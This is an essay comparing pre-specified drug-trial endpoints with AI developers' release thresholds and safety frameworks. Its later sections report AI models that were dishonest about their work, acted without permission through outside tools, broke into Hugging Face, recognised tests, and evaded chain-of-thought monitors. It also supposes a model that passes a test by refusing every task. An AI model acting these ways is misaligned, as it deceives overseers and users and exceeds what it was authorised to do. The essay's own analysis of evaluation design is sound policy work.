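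But some early looks at the data are necessary, because it would be wrong to keep giving patients a drug that is killing them, or a placebo when the drug clearly saves lives. The protocol must therefore state when these looks will happen and what result would end the trial. One common rule, the Haybittle–Peto boundary, allows an early stop for benefit only if the difference is so large that chance would produce it less than one time in 1,000. A useless drug rarely produces a difference that large, so the final test can use a significance threshold close to the usual one. ICH notes that teams generally require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

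In many large trials an independent committee makes these comparisons, and the doctors and most of the sponsor's staff learn only whether the trial will continue. If they knew patients on the drug were doing better, they might start recruiting different patients or judging symptoms differently.

Stopping a trial early for benefit can also leave other effects undetected. PREVENT, a trial of a treatment against recurrent blood clots, ended early because the treatment clearly worked on the primary endpoint. Kaplan and Irvin point out that the trial might also have shown an effect on deaths if it had run to completion.

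In an adaptive trial, the team can change the design after an interim analysis, for instance by dropping a dose that seems too weak. The European Medicines Agency's draft guideline, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, covers changes that the team specified beforehand.

### Large heart trials before and after 2000

If researchers used to choose their outcomes after seeing the data, fewer trials should have succeeded once researchers had to declare their outcomes in advance. Kaplan and Irvin tested this in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements against heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none were registered before publication, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 on were registered before publication, and only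 2 (8%) showed such a benefit.

The later trials also hint at the cause. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If their investigators had been free to choose the outcome, they could have reported those benefits as the main result, and the success rate would have been much closer to that of the earlier period.

Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations for the fall. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed, at 60% before 2000 and 64% after, so the fall can't be explained by newer trials comparing drugs with existing treatments, which is a harder test. Unpublished failures don't explain it either, because nearly all trials of this size are published. Kaplan and Irvin also think it unlikely that researchers had run out of good heart drugs to test, since earlier research had supported nearly all the treatments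 in these trials.

The kind of outcome also changed. The primary outcome was a measure such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery in 16 of the 30 earlier trials, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Such measures may be easier to improve than survival. But the share of trials showing a benefit also fell among those that measured events such as deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, from 7 of 14 in the earlier period to 1 of 21 in the later one.

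As Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge, these findings don't prove that registration caused the change. The sample is small, and much else changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less room for a new treatment to improve outcomes. NHLBI became directly involved in designing and running most trials, and investigators began to account more fully for patients who dropped out.

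The timing also makes it harder to credit registration with the change. "Registered" here means registered before publication, which could be years after the first patient enrolled. Twelve of the 25 later trials had started before Congress passed the 1997 law, so registration can't have shaped their original plans. Registration may partly reflect a stricter research culture that had several causes.

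A low success rate is also normal for very big trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 such trials across medicine, found that 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. That rate of 28% is well above the 8% in the later heart trials. The before-and-after comparison fits the idea that researchers used to pick their outcomes late, but it can't show how much of the fall that practice explains.

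### Switched outcomes in leading journals

Researchers can detect switching directly by comparing the outcomes a trial planned to measure with those it published. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The journals had all endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that allows authors to change an outcome after the trial starts if they declare and explain the change. The team compared each article with a protocol from before the trial, or with the registry entry for the 38 trials that had no such protocol in public.

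The articles correctly reported 74 of the 97 primary outcomes (76%) and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. In 13 trials, at least one primary outcome was missing altogether. The articles also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial. Adding these to the original outcomes gives about 19 per trial, close to the 20 used in the calculation.

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had some discrepancy. Most of the discrepancies concerned secondary outcomes, and the team did not judge whether any changed a trial's conclusion. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite covered 27 studies of switching. In the typical study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the studies also checked whether the switches favoured statistically significant results, and found that they did in half the trials.

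Goldacre's team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. The *Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they use their own judgement about which outcomes to report, and those at *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching is acceptable if it doesn't affect the main results.

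Even when a trial is registered, someone has to check the results against the registered plan and be willing to object. The FDA is in a stronger position to do this than a journal's readers, because it has the protocol from the start and can refuse to approve the drug. If an AI developer published a release threshold in advance, an outsider would have to check that the developer reported the test it had promised.

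### When the endpoint is wrong

A sponsor can fix every part of an endpoint in advance, register it and report it faithfully, and still learn nothing useful about patients. This is a particular risk with surrogate endpoints, which take the place of the outcome that matters. Sponsors use them because trials can then finish sooner and enroll fewer patients. In cancer trials, for example, the primary endpoint is often the time until the disease gets worse, even though the FDA considers survival the more important outcome in almost every case.

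The best-known failure concerns irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, people who have extra beats from the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppress these beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. The FDA had approved both for dangerous rhythm disorders and, with more caution, for milder ones that caused symptoms. By 1989 their makers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

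The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats prevented deaths. The investigators first tried the study drugs on 2,309 patients, most of whom had few or no symptoms. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to receive either that drug or a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already met the surrogate endpoint, suppression of the extra beats.

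In April 1989 the trial's independent safety board reviewed the interim results. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died after an average of 10 months, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated (Journal Watch, 1991). The investigators continued testing a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that trial early too because too many patients died in the first two weeks of treatment (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

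If the primary endpoint had been the suppression of extra beats, encainide and flecainide would almost certainly have passed, and correcting for multiple tests would not have changed that. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a similar problem in a smaller trial. Cowley and colleagues gave another rhythm drug, lorcainide, to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47 others. By the sixth week, nine patients on lorcainide and one on placebo had died. Among the patients whose heart rhythm the investigators could still record, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe irregularities, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was effective against irregular heartbeats.

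The result depends heavily on excluding patients who died. Most of the benefit disappears if each death counts as a failure, with 11 failures among 33 patients in the drug group and 14 among 35 in the placebo group. The FDA describes this approach for events that make later measurement impossible.

ICH lists three kinds of evidence for trusting a surrogate: a plausible biological link to the real outcome, data showing that the surrogate predicts that outcome in patients, and trials showing that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. Extra heartbeats had the first two, and CAST was run to supply the third. Evidence of the third kind may not carry over to a drug that works differently. Lowering LDL cholesterol is a widely used surrogate for preventing heart disease, yet patients who took torcetrapib with a standard cholesterol drug died at a rate 58% higher than those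 on the standard drug alone, according to figures in *Clinical Efficacy and Safety of Ezetimibe on Major Cardiovascular Endpoints*. An AI benchmark raises much the same question, because its score is a surrogate for what people could do with the model outside the test.

Pre-specifying a trial's endpoints lets a statistician calculate how often a useless drug would pass, provided the sponsor keeps to its plan. Whether a pass means patients are better off depends on a medical judgement about the endpoint, which someone has to make before the trial and could get wrong.

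A trial's result also applies only to the population in its protocol. CAST enrolled people who had recently had a heart attack, but doctors came to avoid flecainide in patients with many other kinds of heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors had no direct evidence for avoiding it in those patients.

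## How far AI release thresholds are fixed in advance

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any law required one. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Each document sets capability thresholds, usually before any model has reached them, which is a looser form of pre-specification than a drug trial requires.

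### Two thresholds, part by part

OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity capability became a practical problem in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build, without human help, working zero-day exploits in many well-defended critical systems. These exploits attack flaws unknown to the program's makers. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

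Anthropic has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes a model that compresses two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The table compares both thresholds with the parts of a trial endpoint.

| Part | OpenAI: Critical cyber capability | Anthropic: AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Attacks on well-defended systems without human help | Faster AI progress |
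| Amount | "Many" systems | Twice the earlier pace |
| Comparison | None in the definition | The pace from 2018 to 2024 |
| Tests that count | OpenAI chooses them | Anthropic chooses them |
| Decision rule | Staff weigh test results and expert opinion | Anthropic judges whether a model has reached the threshold |
| Consequence | Safeguards during development and before release | Anthropic covers the risk in published reports on all its released models |
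| Who can change the text | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Both companies fixed the outcome in advance, and Anthropic also gave a number. Neither company specified which score on which test would show that a model meets its definition, so staff have to decide that when they already have the model and its results.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. Anthropic had faced a similar problem in February with Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy at the time also included a lower threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully automate entry-level research work. If Opus 4.6 had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a case showing how it had dealt with the main risks of a model pursuing its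 own goals. Anthropic determined that the model did not cross this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Both companies took precautions while they were unsure, but an outsider with the definitions and the test scores could not have predicted either decision.

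A model that reaches a threshold can still be released. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal advisory group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice. OpenAI later released Astra with restricted access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The decision therefore depended more on what counted as "sufficiently" minimizing the risk than on the threshold, and OpenAI had set no figure for what was sufficient.

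Even a numerical threshold can be unclear. Readers of Anthropic's policy pointed out that doubling the rate of progress could refer to the capabilities of AI systems or to the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic said it meant capabilities. That threshold is probably harder to reach, because a model could double each researcher's output while computing power still limited overall progress. Anthropic did not consider the clarification a significant change to the policy. A statistician would still want the definition settled before anyone applied it to a model, just as a trial endpoint needs to be more specific than "mortality".

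The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework takes a similar approach. A model reaches one of its thresholds if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company runs "early warning" tests with an alert level that a model is meant to hit before it reaches the threshold. This provides a safety margin, but the framework doesn't state what score triggers the alert.

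A system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's tests, can at least show which results counted. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separate evaluations used to assess a threshold from "additional informational assessments", much as a clinical trial separates primary from exploratory endpoints. But a drug sponsor has to make that division in the protocol, while OpenAI published its card in November along with the results.

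### Changes close to a release

Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect. The company dates each one and usually gives a reason. In October 2024 it also reviewed its own compliance during the first year and reported four lapses, which researchers in a drug trial would call protocol deviations:

- Staff finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said the delay had allowed better testing, and extended the interval to six months.
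- They replaced the tasks that the policy had specified for testing whether a model could work on its own, without first amending the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
- In one area the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin in the policy, which was meant to cover a sixfold scale-up of the model. Anthropic said its methods couldn't predict that far ahead with confidence.

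Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. Its explanations are reasonable, and a careful test three days late may well be better than a rushed one on time. But Anthropic set the rule, decided whether it had broken it, judged how much the breach mattered and rewrote the rule afterwards. In a drug trial, the FDA would review a sponsor's account of its own deviations.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of models, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model held to that standard. The new version no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, or against any insider working for a state. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been sensible, since stopping theft by a skilled employee with legitimate access is very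 hard. But when a company relaxes a requirement a week before it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so because the requirement was mistaken or because meeting it was inconvenient.

OpenAI made a larger change on an even tighter schedule. It published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and the next day released o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under the new text. The revision cut the number of risk levels from four to two. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. By 2026 the topic had its own heading in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under European and Californian law.

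The new version also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Writing these conditions down beforehand is better than improvising them under pressure. Still, they let a competitor's conduct affect how much protection OpenAI requires for its own model, whereas a drug company can't ask the FDA to accept more side effects because a competitor has sold a dangerous drug.

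In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. In clinical trial terms, it changed both the endpoint and what happens when a product fails to meet it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new version relies on published safety goals and on reports that estimate the risk from all the company's released models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it.

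OpenAI began its next rewrite of its safety rules after Astra's August results. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said on 18 August that models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds in a document that dated mostly from 2023. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks. It added monitoring throughout development and kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. These measures made the rules stricter, but OpenAI was still deciding what a Critical model required after it had reason to think it had built one.

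In a December 2025 study, researchers graded 12 company frameworks on 65 criteria for managing risk. Scores ranged from 8% to about a third of the maximum, with a median of 18%. The grades cover much more than release thresholds, so a low score doesn't prove that a company's thresholds are vague. But low scores make it harder to argue that strong rules elsewhere in the frameworks compensate for vague thresholds.

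### The European Code and its legal force

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to state in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each serious risk, a signatory normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. If tiers don't suit the risk, the signatory may use another criterion. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

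The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate the model, improvements after testing, and safeguards that work less well than expected. Each signatory chooses the size of its own margin. Anthropic's experience with its sixfold margin suggests why the drafters might have hesitated to set one for everybody. A margin protects people only if someone can estimate how quickly a model's abilities will grow, or how much a test misses.

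Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous if it can complete 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and estimates that its testers might miss up to 10 percentage points of the model's true ability. It could then set the release limit at 40%. If users later find techniques that add 20 points, a model released under this rule with a score of 39% can complete 59% of the tasks, which is above the company's own danger level.

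The Code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused. The duties behind it come from the EU's AI Act, began to apply in August 2025, and bind developers whether or not they have signed. Signatories can use the Code to show that they meet these duties, and other developers must show it another way. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that ignores its legal duties can therefore be fined even though it wrote the acceptance criterion itself.

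Under the Code, companies should record how and why they change their frameworks. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI formally assesses its governance framework at least once a year, and the people who can propose changes include its head of safety systems, chief information security officer and general counsel. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish the new text and justify the change within 30 days of any material change. A company can still change a threshold after seeing a model's results, but these rules make the change visible, so regulators and the public can decide whether to believe the company's reason.

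Outsiders also need to know how a company ran its tests. STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, sets out what model reports should disclose about chemical and biological evaluations, much as CONSORT does for published trials. Endorsing a reporting standard doesn't guarantee that anybody enforces it, as the medical journals' treatment of switched outcomes showed. Even a complete report can describe a test that has little to do with real danger.

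### Benchmarks as surrogate endpoints

Many of the tests behind these thresholds are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. A model might have to find flaws in software or answer questions about handling viruses. Developers can't wait for the harm that matters, a successful attack or an outbreak, before deciding on a release, so they use the score as a surrogate endpoint.

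The three kinds of evidence that the ICH asks for to support a medical surrogate have rough equivalents for AI benchmarks. The tasks should resemble what an attacker has to do. Models with higher scores should also give more help outside the benchmark, for instance in experiments where people attempt realistic tasks with and without a model. And when a developer makes a change that raises or lowers a model's score, the real danger should move in the same direction.

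The last kind of evidence is the hardest to obtain. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop taking actions that users haven't authorised, and its test score improves. The model may now take fewer of these actions everywhere, or it may have learned to detect tests and avoid the actions only during them. In the second case, users would be no safer despite the better score, much as more patients died on encainide and flecainide even though the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats.

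Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reviews OpenAI's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November. The model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads unchanged alignment scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. OpenAI's findings make a good score weaker evidence of good behaviour outside the test, though they don't prove that the scores are wrong.

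Real incidents offer limited validation of safeguards. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested retrospectively whether the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and concluded that they would have. Unlike a benchmark alone, this checks the safeguards against something that actually happened. But it is a single incident, and the testers knew what they were looking for. A stronger check would apply the safeguards to incidents their designers had never seen.

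A benchmark is easier to validate when the harm it is meant to predict is common. Researchers can't compare benchmark scores with the number of engineered pandemics, so they have to use intermediate outcomes such as success at a laboratory task. Unauthorised actions by AI agents are much more common. After release, a developer could count these actions in a random sample of users' sessions and check whether models that did better in testing took fewer of them.

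A benchmark can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a configuration error. OpenAI (2026) reports in the change log of GPT-6 Astra's system card that on 22 September it corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because of such an error. Other benchmarks saturate when the best models get nearly everything right, and then can't distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Either problem would leave a release threshold with little meaning, even if the threshold were an exact number.

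### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CNN, *‘Didn’t quite meet the bar’*, 2026; Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Major developers have rarely abandoned a release on safety grounds, and OpenAI did so based on its own tests and at some commercial cost.

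Jain explained the reasons in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its immediate predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

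OpenAI had hinted publicly that it cared about dishonesty and exceeding permission. When it released GPT-6 Astra, it called the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. A reader could reasonably have guessed that OpenAI would compare GPT-6.1 with GPT-6 in the same way. But the Preparedness Framework sets thresholds only for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, so it doesn't cover either behaviour. Jain described what had gone wrong but didn't give a score that the model should have reached. Some form of the standard existed inside OpenAI, but the public couldn't have applied it beforehand.

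By 22 September, six days before the announcement, OpenAI had also updated some of its alignment evaluations and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. Retesting the older model was good practice because scores on different versions of a test can't be compared. Whether the updates could have influenced the decision depends on whether OpenAI made them before or after seeing GPT-6.1's results.

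An unpublished standard does less damage when a company uses it to withhold a product than to release one. A developer that checks 20 behaviours for problems will sometimes withhold a safe model. This costs the developer money and deprives users of a better product, but it doesn't expose the public to a new danger. The rules for stopping drug trials early have a similar imbalance.

The missing standard matters more for the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's card, as Mowshowitz relays it, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This is at least similar to the dishonesty that had counted against GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had good grounds for treating the two models differently, since GPT-6.1 may have been much worse and also had a problem with permissions. If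 OpenAI had published a limit on how much worse a new model could be, outsiders could have checked whether the company applied the same standard in November as in September.

### Room to change the rules

Developers have good reasons to resist rigid thresholds. Anthropic concluded from its first year that its policy needed more flexibility, and its lapses support that view. Under a strict reading of the policy, staff would have had to keep placeholder tasks when they had better ones, and run a weaker test to finish on time. Drug regulators have had decades to learn which endpoints work, while AI developers wrote most of their thresholds before they had seen models with the relevant abilities. Some of the tests they could have named in 2023 would be too easy to be useful now.

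GPT-6.1 also shows that a fixed list of thresholds can miss a new problem. If the Preparedness Framework's thresholds had been the only grounds for withholding a model, dishonest reports to users could not have stopped the release. Any workable scheme has to let a developer or regulator act on dangers that are not on the list.

The FDA can refuse a drug even if its trial met the primary endpoint. An AI developer could likewise commit to minimum conditions for release and remain free to withhold a model that meets them all. It would give up only the freedom to release a model that fails one. Most of the argument for flexibility concerns new risks and better tests, and the developer could still withhold a model because of a new risk or the result of a better test.

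Developers still need to replace tests, sometimes with easier standards. Clinical researchers handle such changes with dated amendments, which they make while the data are still blinded. Anthropic's log already includes dates, reasons and marked-up texts for many of its changes. It doesn't record which results the people making each change had seen, but Anthropic could add a line to each entry with that information.

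Deciding when to fix the release criterion is harder for AI than for drugs, because developers test models throughout training and there is no single moment when the results are unblinded. By the time a model is ready for release, its developers usually have a good idea of how it will do on familiar tests. An outside evaluator could create such a moment by keeping a separate set of tasks secret until the developer has submitted a final version. The developer could change the criterion freely before that submission. If somebody later found a serious fault in the tasks, the evaluator would void the test and write new tasks, and the release would be delayed.

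### A specimen release criterion

The table below gives an invented criterion for the permissions problem in GPT-6.1. No company or regulator has adopted it. The 1% limit is arbitrary, and a real limit would depend on how much damage an unauthorised action could do.

| Part | Illustrative criterion |
|---|---|
| Product | The exact version of the model, with the tools and safeguards that paying users will get |
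| Outcome | The model takes an action that its instructions don't permit |
| Tasks | 3,000 separate office and programming tasks, which an outside evaluator writes and keeps secret |
| Scoring | Two people who don't know which model they are judging score each task, and a third settles disagreements |
| Events along the way | A task that crashes runs once more. If the model refuses more than 5% of tasks, the test is void |
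| Criterion of success | No more than 19 tasks with an unauthorised action |
| Attempts | One, plus one more with a retrained model and new tasks |
| Consequence | A model that fails both attempts stays inside the company. A model that passes may go on sale if it also meets every other condition |
| Amendments | The developer may change the criterion until it submits the model, and must publish the date, the reason and any results its staff had seen |

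The limit of 19 comes from the same reasoning as the 2.5% convention in drug trials. A model whose true rate of unauthorised actions was exactly 1% would take about 30 such actions in 3,000 tasks on average, and would pass with 19 or fewer only about 2% of the time. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would average 15 and pass about 88% of the time. The test therefore rarely passes a model whose true rate is 1% or higher, but it sometimes fails one whose rate is well below that. The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If many of them were small variations on one another, they would provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent tasks.

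The restriction on attempts matters because a developer can alter a model and try again within days. Even if retraining does not improve the model, one at the 1% limit has a chance of passing at least once of about 4% in two attempts, about 10% in five and about 35% in 20. A drug company can repeat a trial too, but each trial takes years and costs many millions of dollars.

Without the rule about refusals, a model could pass by declining every task, since it would never exceed its permission. Test recognition is harder to deal with. The evaluator could void the test whenever the model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test, but this would favour models that recognise the test and don't mention it. The 2% figure describes the model's behaviour on the evaluator's tasks, and it applies to ordinary users only if the model can't tell their requests from those tasks.

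## Drugs are approved for an indication, and general-purpose models have none

The invented criterion for unauthorised actions covers office and programming tasks. The same model might advise a patient about a dose, tutor a child or search a bank's software for flaws, and passing it would reveal little about how the model performs in these other uses. Drug sponsors don't face this problem because the FDA approves a drug only for an indication, meaning a particular disease in particular patients who take the drug in a particular way.

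### What an indication fixes

The indication appears on the drug's label. *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021) explains that "label" covers all written material about a drug, from its packaging to the prescribing information for doctors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the sponsor must name a recognised disease or condition that the drug treats, prevents, cures or diagnoses, or whose symptoms it relieves. The sponsor must also state any limits on that use, such as when the evidence supports the drug only in patients with mild disease, or when doctors need to keep it for cases where other treatments have failed.

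Each indication needs substantial evidence of effectiveness, and the sponsor may not suggest other uses elsewhere on the label. A separate section lists contraindications, which are situations where the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit.

Much of a trial's design follows from the indication. The sponsor has to enrol people who have the disease and choose an endpoint that matters to them. The indication also determines how much harm is acceptable. Weeks of severe nausea might be acceptable from a drug that helps people survive cancer, but not from one that relieves hay fever.

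### Avastin for breast cancer

Genentech's cancer drug Avastin is thought to work by stopping tumours from growing new blood vessels. The FDA approved it for advanced colon cancer in 2004, lung cancer in 2006, and kidney and brain cancers in 2009, according to FDA's *Avastin (bevacizumab) Information* (2010). In 2008 the agency also gave Avastin accelerated approval for breast cancer that had spread to other parts of the body. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a promising drug while it gathers further evidence of benefit.

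The evidence for using Avastin against breast cancer came from a trial that added it to a standard chemotherapy drug. Patients on the combination typically went about 5.5 months longer before their cancer got worse, but they did not live significantly longer. The FDA required Genentech to confirm the delay in two more trials. In those trials, the delay was only 0.9 to 2.9 months (Pazdur, 2010, *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*). None of the four breast cancer trials showed a significant gain in survival. Avastin's side effects included serious bleeding, strokes and heart attacks, which killed about 1% of the patients in the trials.

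Pazdur, who ran the FDA's office for cancer drugs, argued for withdrawing Avastin's breast cancer indication, and his reasons depended on the disease. Metastatic breast cancer is essentially incurable, so doctors aim to relieve symptoms and prolong life without making patients' lives worse. Since 1999 the FDA had recommended survival as the endpoint for drugs used as the first treatment for metastatic disease, although it accepted measurements from scans when earlier treatments had failed. The trials also enrolled patients with few or no symptoms, so they provided little evidence that Avastin relieved symptoms.

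The FDA commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, made the withdrawal final in November 2011. KFF Health News' *FDA Pulls Approval Of Avastin For Breast Cancer* quotes her as saying there was "no benefit to breast cancer patients that would justify its risks". Avastin stayed on the market for the other cancers. The FDA could make both decisions because it weighed the drug's benefits and risks for each cancer separately, rather than asking only whether the drug was safe.

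### The argument against a release endpoint

Stein and Dunlop observed in 2023 that foundation models have no single context of use. Taken further, their point becomes an argument against pre-specified release tests:

1. An endpoint needs a stated use, because the use determines whom to study, what to measure and how much harm to accept.
2. A general-purpose model has no stated use.
3. Therefore no endpoint can settle whether a general-purpose model is safe.

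If a developer tests a model on a broad sample of everything people ask, the overall result can hide a high rate of harm in one use. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 5% of conversations about medicine doses and 0.1% of all others. If 1% of conversations concern doses, the overall rate is about 0.15%, and the model meets a limit of 0.2%. A regulator that looked at medical advice separately would probably refuse to approve the model.

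The model might also stop passing after its release. If questions about doses grew to 10% of conversations, the overall rate would rise to about 0.6% without any change to the model. The average depends on what people do with the model after its release, which the developer can't fix in advance. So the argument holds for any single score meant to cover every use, but not for all endpoints, because an endpoint can measure something other than success in a particular use.

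### Endpoints for a harm

Phase 1 trials often measure a drug's harms in healthy volunteers, who have no disease for it to treat. Similarly, an evaluator can test whether an AI model helps an amateur make a pathogen, regardless of what else people might use the model for. The evaluator can choose the tasks and the limit beforehand, and a regulator can block a model that exceeds it. Premise 1 is therefore false for endpoints that measure harm.

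Passing such a test doesn't make a model safe in the FDA's sense, because the test doesn't measure benefit. A death rate of about 1% was too high for Avastin in breast cancer because the drug had not been shown to extend lives. The FDA might well have accepted the same rate for a drug that cured half the patients. A regulator that measures only harm needs some other basis for deciding how much harm to allow.

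One way to avoid the problem is to demand no harm at all, a standard the FDA doesn't apply to drugs. MeriTalk reported that in his May 2026 interview, Hassett wanted Mythos tested to make sure it "doesn't cause any harm" to American businesses or the government.

Some abilities are also hard to classify as harmful. A stroke is bad for any patient, but the ability to find software flaws can help engineers repair them and criminals exploit them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a score of 89.6% on a test of rediscovering software flaws among the model's benchmark results. The same page gives the model's cybersecurity ability as a reason for restricting access. Anyone who sets a limit on that score also has to consider who will use the model.

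### Off-label use

Drugs are often used outside their approved indications, so they differ less sharply from general-purpose models than Premise 2 implies. Once a drug is on the market, doctors can generally prescribe it for any purpose they judge medically appropriate, and prescribing it outside its label is called off-label use. Bodie collected estimates that 12% to 38% of prescriptions in doctors' offices are off-label, and more than half of cancer drug use is off-label. A 2006 study found that 21% of prescriptions were off-label and that strong scientific evidence supported only about a quarter of those.

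Doctors could still prescribe Avastin for breast cancer after the FDA withdrew the indication. Federal officials said Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, would keep paying for it, according to California Healthline's *FDA Withdraws Approval of Avastin for Breast Cancer*.

Drug regulation works even though people don't always keep to the tested uses. Before a drug is used off-label, a state-licensed doctor examines the patient and decides whether the untested use is worth the risk. The drug's maker may share some information about such uses but can face heavy penalties for promoting them. In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion in a case that included off-label promotion.

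People who use a chatbot decide for themselves what to use it for, usually without anyone in the doctor's position. Off-label use of a drug mainly endangers the patient, who can discuss it with the doctor and refuse, whereas someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's network endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

An AI developer usually runs its model on servers it controls, so it can cut off misuse after release, whereas a drug company can't make a pill stop working when a patient takes it for the wrong disease. Developers lose this advantage when they publish a model for download.

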